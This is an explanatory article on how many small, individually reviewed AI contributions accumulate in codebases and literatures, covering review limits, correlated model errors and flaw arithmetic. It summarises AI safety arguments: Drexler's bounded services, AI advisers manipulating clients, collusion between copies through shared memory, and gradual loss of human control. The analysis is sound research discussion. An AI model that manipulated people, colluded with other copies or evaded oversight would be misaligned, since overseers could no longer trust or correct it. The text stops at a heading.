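# Cumulative effects of many small AI contributions to shared systems

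## Small AI contributions and the shared systems they enter

The cumulative effects of AI contributions are the changes that many separate pieces of AI-made work together make to a shared system. A *shared system* is a lasting structure that many contributors add to and many people rely on, such as a codebase (all the source code behind a program), a scientific literature or an encyclopedia. Hardly anyone reads all of a large shared system. People inspect the pieces as they arrive and trust the rest.

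AI systems now produce a large share of those pieces. Most are small, such as a change to a few files or a new paragraph. An AI system typically makes each one in a single session, and reviewers usually check each one separately. What can still go wrong or right with the total when every contribution is small and acceptable?

### One code change, from request to use

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an online shop dates its invoices by the clock of a server in Ireland, so a customer in Sydney who orders at breakfast gets an invoice with the previous day's date. A developer at the shop reports the problem on GitHub, the website where the team keeps its code, and assigns it to GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. The agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps.

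GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a coding agent that works in its own temporary environment, where it can read and edit code and run tests. It can change only one repository (a project's stored code and history) and open exactly one pull request for each task. Each session stops after 59 minutes, even if the work is unfinished, and GitHub advises users to split larger tasks into smaller ones.

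Such a session is an *episode*, meaning one run of an AI system on one task, with a start, an end and limited time and resources. It is also *bounded*, meaning limited in scope as well as in task, time and resources, much like the task-by-task AI services that the researcher Eric Drexler has described. "Bounded" describes the session and not the later effects of its output, since the invoice fix may run for ten years after the 59-minute session ends.

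During the episode, the agent finds the code that sets the invoice's date, writes a ten-line function that converts the server's time to the customer's, and adds a test. It saves the work as a *commit* (one recorded change to a codebase) on a branch (a copy of the code kept separate from the main version). Then it opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of commits that others can check before anyone merges them into the codebase. The function and its test are the episode's *contribution*, meaning what it adds to the shared system.

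GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the remaining stages, review and merge. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the agent or a developer revises, and someone merges the change once it has the required approvals and has passed the automatic checks. The function then runs on every invoice. Other developers and later episodes read it, copy it and build on it. It is now a *persistent artifact*, an output that stays in use after the episode that made it ends.

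### What each reviewer sees

Every step between the pull request and the merge is a *local check*, a review or test that someone applies to one contribution on its own. Each check covers different problems and misses others.

The developer who asked Copilot for the fix knows what it is for, but if the project requires approvals, GitHub does not count that developer's approval, so someone else has to review the change. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the reviewer sees a page with tabs containing the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automatic tests, any warnings from code scanners, and the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after. GitHub also keeps a log of the agent's reasoning and tool use during the session, and reviewers can trace commits back to it.

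Google tells its engineers, in *What to look for in a code review*, that the review tool usually shows only a few lines around a change. Four new lines can look fine in that view, but a reviewer who opens the whole file may find that they are inside a 50-line block that should be split up. Earlier research summarised in *CG-Diff* (2026) found that reviewers understand why someone made a change more easily than how it relates to other parts of the codebase.

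In the invoice case, the reviewer sees ten tidy lines and a passing test. If another file already contains a function that converts times between zones, the reviewer has to remember it, because nothing in the diff mentions it. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories and found that 6.5% named an existing item outside the change. In one project, a reviewer pointed an agent to a function that the team used more often, in a file the change hadn't touched. Farrag's method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. The odds of such a reference rose by about a third for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Comments on human pull requests followed a similar pattern, so reviewers' narrow view comes with reviewing changes one at a time, whoever wrote them.

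In a book on its engineering practice, Google describes three kinds of approval for a code change. A fellow engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the code belongs there. Someone trained in the programming language checks that it follows the company's conventions. One person often fills all three roles. Google encourages reviewers to approve a change that improves the codebase instead of holding out for a perfect one. It also asks them to keep the whole system in mind, but none of the three approvals covers the system as a whole.

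The automatic checks are narrower still. A *test suite* is a collection of automatic checks that a program behaves as intended. Bender gives a very simple example in *Testing Overview*, a test that has a calculator subtract 5 from 2 and checks that the result is −3. Most tests are small like this because small tests run fast and fail for clear reasons. But a test of one unit of code cannot detect a change in behaviour anywhere else, as Graves explains in *Larger Testing*. Google also runs larger tests of whole systems, but these are slow. They also span the work of several teams, so it is often unclear who should maintain them, and Graves writes that tests without a clear owner deteriorate.

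*Static analysis* is the automatic inspection of code for likely faults without running it. It can find, for example, a test that never runs. Google puts more than 50,000 changes a day through its static analysis platform. Because the codebase has several billion lines, the tools concentrate on the files that a change affects and usually show warnings only for edited files or lines. Almost all of them analyze one function at a time. One exception, which many teams have switched on, is a check that warns when a change makes the finished program much bigger. Teams can monitor this property of the whole program because it is a single number that a machine can measure after every change.

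The shop's second time-conversion function is harder to catch. It works, it has a test, and it causes no trouble until the rules on invoice dates change and somebody has to find both functions and change them in the same way. Programmers call this *technical debt*, meaning shortcuts in code that save effort now but make later changes harder. The term comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) describes the extra work a shortcut causes as interest and removing the shortcut as repayment. On that account, the debt matters only if someone means to change the system, which is nearly always the case for software in active use.

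Thirty episodes might fix thirty date problems in the shop's code over a year. The number of ways the code converts times, and whether they agree, are *whole-system properties*, meaning features of the total, such as coherence, diversity or reliability, that no single contribution has. A reviewer could correctly approve all thirty changes without ever examining either property.

### A paragraph in a scientific paper

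AI-written prose can enter shared systems in a similar way. A biologist finishing a manuscript asks an AI language model for a paragraph on earlier studies of an enzyme. In one session, the model writes five sentences with four references. The biologist corrects a date and pastes the paragraph into the introduction. Co-authors read the draft. The journal sends it to two or three referees, who judge whether the study is sound and worth publishing, and may well skim a competent introduction. After publication, other scientists cite the paper, review articles draw on it, and AI companies may train later models on its text.

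Each of these readers has only one manuscript, so they can tell whether the five sentences are accurate but can't see the other introductions people are writing about the same enzyme that month. The same model may have suggested the same four references for those introductions, in much the same words. The literature as a whole can therefore draw on a narrower range of the field's past work even when every paragraph in it is fair.

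Text in papers differs from code in two ways. A paragraph has no test suite, so the local check is people reading it. A published paragraph also normally stays as it is, and any correction has to come from later papers, whereas a programmer can rewrite a poor function the next week.

### Number, quality and sum

People who argue about AI contributions often conflate three claims: that there are many contributions, that each one is poor, and that together they have properties nobody chose.

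More than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, some 110 million, began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026). At Google, the AI-generated share of new code had reached 75% by April, according to *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (Semafor, 2026). *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. These figures measure different things, and none of them shows whether AI has made the codebases better or worse.

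The evidence on quality is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared pull requests from five agents with human ones. Pull requests from all five agents were merged faster on average, perhaps because they were good, or only because people give agents easy jobs such as updating documentation. Those from four of the five also drew more comments than human ones. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that 64.9% gave AI-authored pull requests less initial trust than human ones. If some doubt remained unresolved, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human one, though these answers measure reviewers' caution rather than the quality of the code.

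The claim about the sum does not depend on either of the others. Thirty excellent programmers who never spoke to one another could leave the shop with thirty flawless time-conversion functions. A better model would write each function better but might still leave thirty of them. Many mediocre contributions can do little lasting harm if people keep tidying up after them. Cumulative effects depend only on the sum, which cannot be determined by counting contributions or grading them one by one.

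### What may differ from human accumulation

Small contributions were adding up in shared systems long before AI. The common law grew out of single judgments, and the *Oxford English Dictionary* out of quotations that volunteers copied onto slips of paper and posted in. Google's advice to its code reviewers, written with people's changes in mind, was that most systems become complex through many small changes that add up. Bender imagines a team of 100 engineers so careful that each writes only one bug a month, and calculates that together they still produce five new bugs every working day.

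Small contributions can also add up to something good. At one point in 2005, engineers had to withdraw more than 80% of the releases of the program that answers Google's search queries because of bugs that affected users. The engineer in charge then required every new change to come with tests. Each test was small, but anyone on the team could run it from then on. Bender reports that within a year the number of emergency releases had halved, even though the team was making more changes than ever.

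Accumulation is not new with AI, but AI may change the conditions under which it turns out well, most obviously the volume of contributions. GitHub now handles 7.4 billion commits a month, six times as many as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. The hours that people spend reading code have probably not grown as much. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories, though someone may have looked at them without leaving a record. In repositories that had both agent and human pull requests, the agents' were reviewed slightly more often, 71% against 65%. But only 8% of the reviewed agent pull requests had been reviewed by people alone, compared with 25% of the reviewed human ones.

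The speed of contributions matters separately from their volume. People often discover a mistake in a shared system when it causes a problem in the next thing they build. If each addition takes an hour instead of a month, there is less time to notice and repair the mistake, and several layers may be built on it before anyone finds it.

A hundred AI episodes may all run on one model, whereas a hundred programmers have had different teachers and have different bad habits. Sharing a model makes *correlated errors* likely, which are mistakes that tend to occur together because the contributors share a model, training data or habits. Suppose a hundred contributors each write a function, and each has a 1% chance of getting the leap-year rule wrong. If they err independently, on average one function will be faulty, and it will disagree with the other ninety-nine. If they always err together, the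 average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that every function is right and a 1% chance that they are all wrong and agree with one another. Reviewers from the same source may not help much in that case, and AI now often both writes and reviews a pull request. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) calls this closed-loop AI review, a term that does not rule out human involvement. Consistency also has benefits. Google values it partly because a tool that changes every instance of something is easier to write when everyone does it the same way.

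Finally, an agent by default has no memory of earlier episodes. A programmer who wrote a time-conversion function in March will probably remember it in May, but an agent that starts work in May has only the repository, the task and whatever notes people have left for it. GitHub lets teams store standing instructions for Copilot in the repository, and on some paid plans it offers a preview of a memory feature that stores details the agent has learned about a project. Both help only with what a person or an agent in an earlier episode wrote down. A later developer also can't count on being able to ask the author what a line was for. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of practitioners named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, twice the share who said so about human-authored changes.

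## How finished AI work keeps acting through what it leaves behind

When the invoice agent's session ends, the shop is left with ten lines of code, a test and a log. The agent cannot return to its work unless somebody starts a new session, which many people find reassuring. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes a detailed case for building advanced AI out of limited tasks like this one.

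### Drexler's model of AI services

Drexler proposed *comprehensive AI services* as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as a single powerful agent that improves itself and pursues its goals indefinitely. In his model, general ability belongs to a large pool of services. One translates, another plans routes, and others coordinate the rest. No single service has to do everything, provided that the pool includes services that develop new ones. Services, he wrote, are typically "optimized to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is a translation system. Its goal is only to translate the current sentence, however much history or chemistry it draws on to do that well.

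He applied the same reasoning to AI research and development, which consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training algorithms and building benchmarks. He wrote that "optimizing an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task". Developers can automate these tasks one at a time. Because "stable systems build stable systems", AI can then speed up its own improvement without any system rewriting itself.

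An agent with an open-ended goal has reasons to protect itself and gather resources, since both help with almost any long-term goal. The argument for safety is that a system whose goal ends with the task would waste effort by doing either, so developers who train it to be fast and cheap to run will tend to remove any capacity it might have used to do so.

Drexler has since revised part of this view. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, summarise and write code, and developers fit it to a narrow role with instructions or further training. He still thinks the services model describes how people use AI, but he also thinks general agents may be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people will probably build them. He has pointed out that more capable models attract more use, so more copies run and unintended consequences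 increase.

### What the four bounds limit

A Copilot session is a service in Drexler's sense, with limits on its task, time, resources and scope.

Bounding the task limits what the system works towards. Drexler compares this to vehicle design, where a race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record. But the bound doesn't limit what people do with the output. The shop's payroll team might find the time-conversion function and use it to date overtime shifts, though nobody tested it for that.

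The time limit restricts how long the system can plan, act and correct itself, which rules out both long-range schemes and follow-up. The agent can't check what its function does when Sydney's clocks change in October, although the function will still be running then.

Resources include computing power, memory and information. Drexler values this limit on resources partly because a system with little to spare can't do much elaborate planning outside its task. Other people pay to keep the output. The shop pays a little each time the function runs, and rather more each time a developer has to work out what it does.

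A system's scope covers what it may act on and which side effects are acceptable. Drexler's example is self-driving car software, which drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. Copilot can't release anything to the shop's customers, but the developer who merges its pull request often can, and the ten lines then end up everywhere the shop's software is used.

Drexler wrote that the distant effects of bounded tasks "will contribute no value and hence will be unintended", and suggested penalizing systems, during their design, for side effects that people would care about. That requires predicting the side effects. The harm from a wrong date on an invoice is fairly easy to predict. The harm from one more time-conversion function is harder to predict because it depends on how many the shop already has and on what the shop changes next year.

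### Who or what receives the artifact

An artifact's influence is steadiest when machines run it. The invoice function acts on every sale until someone replaces it, without anyone deciding each time that it should. Such influence can last for decades. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved memory by storing years as two digits, and companies spent much of the late 1990s finding and fixing the resulting errors. Copies of code are exact and cost almost nothing. While code is in only one repository, a developer can easily withdraw it by reversing the commit, but withdrawing it becomes harder once other programs depend on it. In 2016 a programmer removed an 11-line package called left-pad from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and other people's software failed to build until npm restored it. Reversing a commit also doesn't undo its past effects, so the shop's customers would still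 have their wrongly dated invoices.

A document can keep influencing the beliefs and decisions of people who relied on it, even after the document is gone. They repeat it inexactly, often stating a conclusion without its caveats. A correction has to reach each of them, and nobody keeps a list of readers. For example, scientists continue to cite papers that journals have retracted.

Drexler examined one danger in this channel, that an AI adviser may manipulate its clients. Suppose a client accepts a piece of advice with probability *p*, and the advice is worth *v* if followed and nothing if rejected. An adviser trained to produce good results is in effect trained to increase *p* × *v*, so it can gain by being more persuasive. If developers instead score the advice only on *v*, its value if accepted, being more persuasive doesn't raise the score. Drexler thought this would remove the adviser's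 reason to manipulate, but he warned that if clients choose among advisers, the most appealing may win the market even when their advice is harmful.

Agents in later episodes learn how a project does things largely from the files they find in it. If the shop's time conversion sits in the billing code, an agent fixing delivery dates may copy the pattern and put another conversion in the delivery code. Notes that an agent writes for the next session have the same effect by design. Agents can keep imitating a pattern after someone deletes the original, and because the imitations aren't labeled, withdrawing the pattern means searching for them. To make collusion between AI systems difficult, Drexler recommended, among other safeguards, running fixed copies that remember nothing from one problem to the next. A shared repository weakens this safeguard because it gives the copies that read and write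 it a common memory.

When later models are trained on an artifact, nobody can easily find or remove what they learned from it. Drexler stressed that each released version of an AI system can be a fixed piece of software, which helps with testing. But a fixed model also stays the same when someone corrects a web page it learned from. The developer can leave the page out of the next training run, but every copy of the old model keeps what it learned for as long as people use it. One paragraph normally has very little effect on a model, though a habit repeated across millions of paragraphs can have a strong one.

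Some artifacts are new AI services. An agent might spend an hour building a system that sorts a shop's customer complaints, and the system might then run a million times. Each run is bounded, but the hour of building doesn't limit the number of runs. Copying the system also takes little effort. Drexler contrasts downloading software with human schooling, in which students spend millions of person-years every year learning elementary mathematics.

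How hard such a service is to withdraw depends on who holds the copies. A company that runs the service on its own computers can switch it off or correct it for everyone at once. Drexler calculated that if *N* copies are in use and developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that any particular copy meets a given error is at most 1/*N*, or one in a million for a million self-driving cars. Thirty separately written time-conversion functions don't have this advantage. The calculation assumes that someone notices the error and can update every copy, which a company can't do for copies that users have downloaded and run themselves. In either case, withdrawing or correcting the service doesn't remove what it has already produced.

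### Whether the services would stay bounded

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, doubted that bounded services could compete with unified agents. Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something competitive. Many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write the comments, for example, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed through conversations and reading, that changed during the writing. Ngo was unsure how one service could do the understanding and another the writing.

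Ngo also expected pressure to remove people from the process. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategy, or on another system's execution of it, has little left to do. Something must then combine the services, and Ngo suspected that this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and very long episodes to carry out and monitor its plans. Ngo guessed Drexler would reply that the overseer could also be built from bounded services. That leaves them disagreeing about how well an overseer divided this way would compete.

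Ngo was right about some of this, since one general language model now does work that Drexler expected to divide among many systems. Companies still sell much of that work in short sessions, but GitHub's 59-minute limit on a general model is a product setting that it could change. The limits on today's coding agents therefore depend more on companies' choices than on what the technology can do.

### How harm might build up without a planner

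Other writers describe harms that could arise even if no system ever schemed or exceeded its limits. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an influential account in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, but much less well for goals that are harder to measure, such as preventing crime. Christiano expected machine learning to widen that gap because it can test enormous numbers of strategies against whatever people measure. For a while, people would notice the failures, improve their measures and add restrictions. Eventually the system would become too complex for them to repair by reasoning about it, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

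The optimisers in Christiano's story are far more powerful than an agent fixing invoice dates, so the story applies only partly. But software teams face a similar gap, because they can immediately measure whether a change passes its tests but may not learn for years whether it has made the codebase harder to understand.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in 2021 by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, focuses on the process rather than the agents. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In Critch's main story, companies adopt AI management tools because their rivals do, and then trade more and more with other automated companies. These companies supply people with cheap goods for a time, but eventually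 use up resources that people need to survive. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and the ending stays the same because competition drives every version.

If that is right, correcting one company or one AI system may not be enough. Critch recommended both giving the agents better aims and easing the competition between them. One objection is that a company whose AI really served its shareholders would also be fully automated and trade in the same network, and the story does not make clear when that company would start using its resources against their interests. Critch's idea is easier to accept for shared code, where a team can replace one coding model with another, keep approving changes one at a time, and end up with much the same codebase.

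In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that smaller AI risks, usually classed as ethical or social, could accumulate past critical thresholds and lead to existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord had described such a catastrophe as a single decisive event. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights each weaken society's ability to absorb the next shock, until one shock causes a collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts a similar definition of accumulating risk and concludes that much of its management would have to happen where AI enters society. Limits on individual AI systems act before that point.

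*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed argument of this kind. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence fades. People also become less able to steer these systems, because strikers lose their leverage and consumers have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented. Many separate decisions to use the cheaper or better worker are enough to cause all this, even if no AI system seeks power.

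Their mechanism is the replacement of people, not the build-up of finished work. It supports the worry about artifacts mainly by analogy, because in both cases many reasonable local decisions add up to a result nobody chose. All four accounts are arguments about what could happen, and none includes measurements of a codebase or a literature.

### Whether planning, inspection and adaptation answer the worry

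Drexler's strongest reply is that bounded services leave no agent to plan across tasks. A lasting agent might hide something in the shop's code for its own later use, but a system with no goal beyond the invoice task gains nothing by doing so. This is a good answer to deliberate misuse of the channel, as long as the bounds hold. But selection still happens, because teams keep code that passes the tests and readers pass on text that sounds right. After thousands of episodes, the shared system consists of what people kept or passed on, even if no AI system aimed for that result in any episode.

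Drexler accepted much of this. He expected whole economies of AI services to show something like self-preservation, because people tend not to scrap software that provides value, but he objected to calling this a will. He also thought harmful interactions between services would be routine, and wanted more research on when coupled services start to behave like an agent.

Finished work is easier to inspect than an agent in the middle of a task because it doesn't change. Ten reviewers can read the same function, run it on a thousand test dates and come back to it next week. Drexler counted this among the main advantages of separating development from use, and proposed that many different AI critics examine each output. But reviewers still need time to do the inspecting. Many agent pull requests already go without a recorded review, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast,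 large and complex for people to supervise closely. AI critics could make up some of the shortfall if they don't tend to miss the same problems as the author. Even a thorough inspection of the time-conversion function wouldn't show reviewers that the payroll team will start using it in March.

Institutions may also adapt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only the feedback that makes matters worse. The societies they describe move towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight over new technologies. People also act on what they expect, so widespread fear of losing control to AI could change policy well before that happened.

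Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them, and that those who hold out would lose to those who don't. Christiano, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), described a point beyond which people could no longer reverse the handover, because reversing it would conflict with the goals of the AI systems doing nearly all the work. Jedlička's criticism shows that the scenarios leave out something important, but it does not show that opposition would arrive in time. People may also see no reason to act when a literature narrows slowly, because the change is harder to notice than a crashed website, which engineers respond to within minutes.

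These replies support the conclusion that nothing in a bounded process was working towards distant effects, but they do not establish that its consequences are bounded. If a tourist has an AI system translate a menu, orders lunch and deletes the text, the translation probably has no further effects. Once people keep and reuse an output, however, the limits on the process that produced it are a poor guide to how far its effects will spread. If nothing in the process was working towards those effects, there is no adversary to deal with, but a search for bad intentions will also find nothing, even where the total effects are bad.

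Containing the consequences would require limits on the artifact itself, such as an expiry date, an owner, or a record of which programs depend on it. Those limits have a drawback, because lasting effects are often the reason for doing the work. The online shop, for example, wants its invoices to carry the right date for as long as it sends them.

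## Why parts that pass review can form a whole that fails

Contributions that remain in a shared system can do harm together even when reviewers were right to approve each one. The economist Alfred Kahn noticed this pattern when the railway stopped carrying passengers to Ithaca, New York. Travellers usually drove or flew in good weather and took the train when snow made that difficult. Each choice was sensible, but together they left the railway with too little income to run trains in any weather.

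Kahn (1966), in *The tyranny of small decisions*, imagined a hundred customers whose separate choices of *x* lead the market to a large outcome, *X*. Kahn pointed out that the same customers might have rejected *X* if asked to vote on it directly (quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, 2016). Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the idea to the loss of good farmland and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades. The online shop's thirty time-conversion functions accumulated in the same way, without anyone deciding to have that many.

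Kahn's argument explains how people can end up with a total that nobody chose, but not why the total should be worse than its parts. At least five mechanisms can make it worse, and each has a simple formula.

### Rare flaws add up

Suppose, for illustration, that a team reviews so carefully that only one accepted change in a thousand contains a serious flaw. If each change has a chance *p* of being flawed, independently of the others, the chance that *N* accepted changes include at least one flaw is

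1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one change is clean, and raising it to the power *N* gives the chance that all *N* changes are. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one flaw is 50% after 693 changes and 99.3% after 5,000. On average, 5,000 changes contain five flaws, whether or not the flaws are independent.

A better model might cut *p* to 0.01%, which would reduce the chance of at least one flaw in 5,000 changes to 39%. But if the team then used the model to make ten times as many changes, the chance would be back at 99.3%.

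How much this matters depends on how much damage one flaw can do. A single security hole may let an intruder into a whole system, so for security the worst change can matter more than the average one. By contrast, an encyclopedia with five wrong sentences in every 5,000 would still be remarkably good.

### Repair and the stock of flaws

That calculation leaves out repair. If each month *a* new flaws arrive and people fix a fraction *r* of the existing ones, the number of flaws levels off at *a*/*r*, where repairs equal arrivals. A hypothetical codebase that gains 100 flaws a month and loses 10% of its existing ones would level off at 1,000 flaws. Starting from none, it would have about 720 after a year and 920 after two.

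When users find flaws by running into them, the number fixed each month can grow with the number present, because twice as many flaws cause about twice as many complaints. But the complaints must reach someone with time to act on them. If 100 new flaws arrive each month and the team can fix only 90, the backlog grows by ten a month for as long as the project lasts.

For years, though, the team with the fixed capacity would seem to be doing better. After twelve months it would have 120 flaws outstanding, against about 720 in the other codebase, and it would not fall behind for more than eight years. If arrivals doubled to 200 from the start, it would fall behind within 15 months. The current number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to whether a project is under control. How long flaws survive is a more useful measure, and researchers have measured it for AI commits in open-source projects.

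The computer scientist Meir Lehman described a similar trade-off between growth and upkeep, starting with data from a 1968 study of programming at IBM. His paper *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* lists eight laws for software used in the real world. The second is that as people develop a program, "its complexity increases unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". Lehman called this work "anti regressive" and noted that it leaves less effort for new features. If a team skips it, every later change becomes harder, so growth slows either way.

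Lehman's seventh law, on declining quality, points to flaws that no reviewer of changes could catch. Every program contains assumptions about the world, and some become false while the code stays the same. If a government changed the dates of daylight saving, all the shop's time-conversion functions might go wrong at once without a commit.

Critics objected to the word "laws" because the patterns might reflect one company's habits in the 1970s, and the best data set had only about twenty points. Lehman answered that data from several other systems at least did not contradict the laws, but admitted that he had chosen the word partly by intuition. The second law is also hard to refute, since whenever a program becomes simpler, anyone can say that somebody did the necessary work, so the law is more useful as a reminder to plan for that work.

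### Parts that work alone and fail together

In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because one program gave the force of its thrusters in imperial units and another program expected metric ones. Either program could have worked with a partner that used the same units. The fault was in the combination, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of parts. Among *N* modules (separate parts of a program), the number of pairs is

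*N*(*N* − 1)/2

A program with 100 modules has 4,950 pairs of modules, and one with 200 has 19,900. If one pair in a thousand clashed, again for illustration, doubling the number of modules would raise the expected number of clashes from about five to about twenty. A reviewer of a change to one of the 200 modules would have 199 pairs to consider, but would usually see only a few lines of one module.

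In a well-designed program, programmers keep most pairs of modules from affecting each other. Suppose they divide the 200 modules into 20 groups of ten and let each group interact with the others only through one agreed interface. That leaves 900 pairs of modules within groups and 190 pairs of groups, together about a twentieth of the original number. With boundaries like these, a codebase can grow a great deal without becoming much more dangerous to change.

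The boundaries protect the program only while contributors respect them. An agent hurrying to fix delivery dates might read the billing group's data directly, and its change could pass every test while creating a new way for problems to spread between the two parts. Lehman observed that interactions tend to increase "in an unstructured pattern" as people make successive changes. Interactions also occur in prose, where two encyclopedia articles can each follow a respectable source and still give different dates for the same battle.

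### Errors that cancel

Many small errors can also add up harmlessly. Suppose 1,000 people each estimate how long one part of a huge project will take, and each estimate is typically off by a day in either direction. If the errors are independent, most of the overestimates and underestimates cancel, and the total is typically off by only about 32 days.

The result changes if the errors are even slightly related. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. If each error has a typical size σ and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the sum (the square of its typical error) is

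*N*σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

If the errors were independent, the total variance would be *N*σ². The rest comes from correlations between pairs of contributors, and there are so many pairs that a correlation too weak to notice between any two contributors can account for most of the variance. With 1,000 contributors and an illustrative ρ of 0.01, the variance is about 11 times what independent errors would give, and the project estimate is typically wrong by 105 days instead of 32.

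Dividing *N* by the expression in square brackets gives the number of independent contributors whose average would be equally reliable. In this example, that number is 91. Adding more contributors hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

Errors cancel only if somebody adds or averages the contributions. If one function dates a shop's invoices a day early and another dates its deliveries a day late, the shop has two bugs that don't offset each other. In code, the main danger of correlated errors is that the same flaw appears in many places and reviewers miss it in all of them.

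### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. It focused on questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since any two good models will share many right answers. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes even when their companies and designs differed.

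Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so a measure of how similar models are has to correct for their accuracy. The corrected measure is 0 when models agree no more than their accuracy would predict, and it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Harder questions did not explain much of the trend.

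Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three leading models gave the most accurate majority vote, 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven, so having fewer errors can matter more than having more varied ones.

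Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same average ability would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

People's errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. These figures compare answers to the same question. Errors in two different tasks, such as an invoice fix and a change to the search page, are probably much less correlated.

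The best evidence about code comes from a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed a screening of 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran those 48 on a million more.

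Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. But in 429 cases at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one can sometimes contain them. Programs by different agents in different languages made this mistake and still passed the screening.

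Ron and colleagues also simulated groups of three programs that decide by majority vote. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. One very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, so much of the benefit came from outvoting it. Even so, programs with related errors can make a more reliable system if something compares their answers.

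Code can look alike without containing the same mistakes. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied programming contest entries from 2019 to 2026 and found that more of them now use 42 as the starting value for their random numbers. The number is a programmers' joke that AI models seem to have learned. Burtch argues that AI is making the wording of code more uniform, but not necessarily the approach behind it.

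### When one model reviews another

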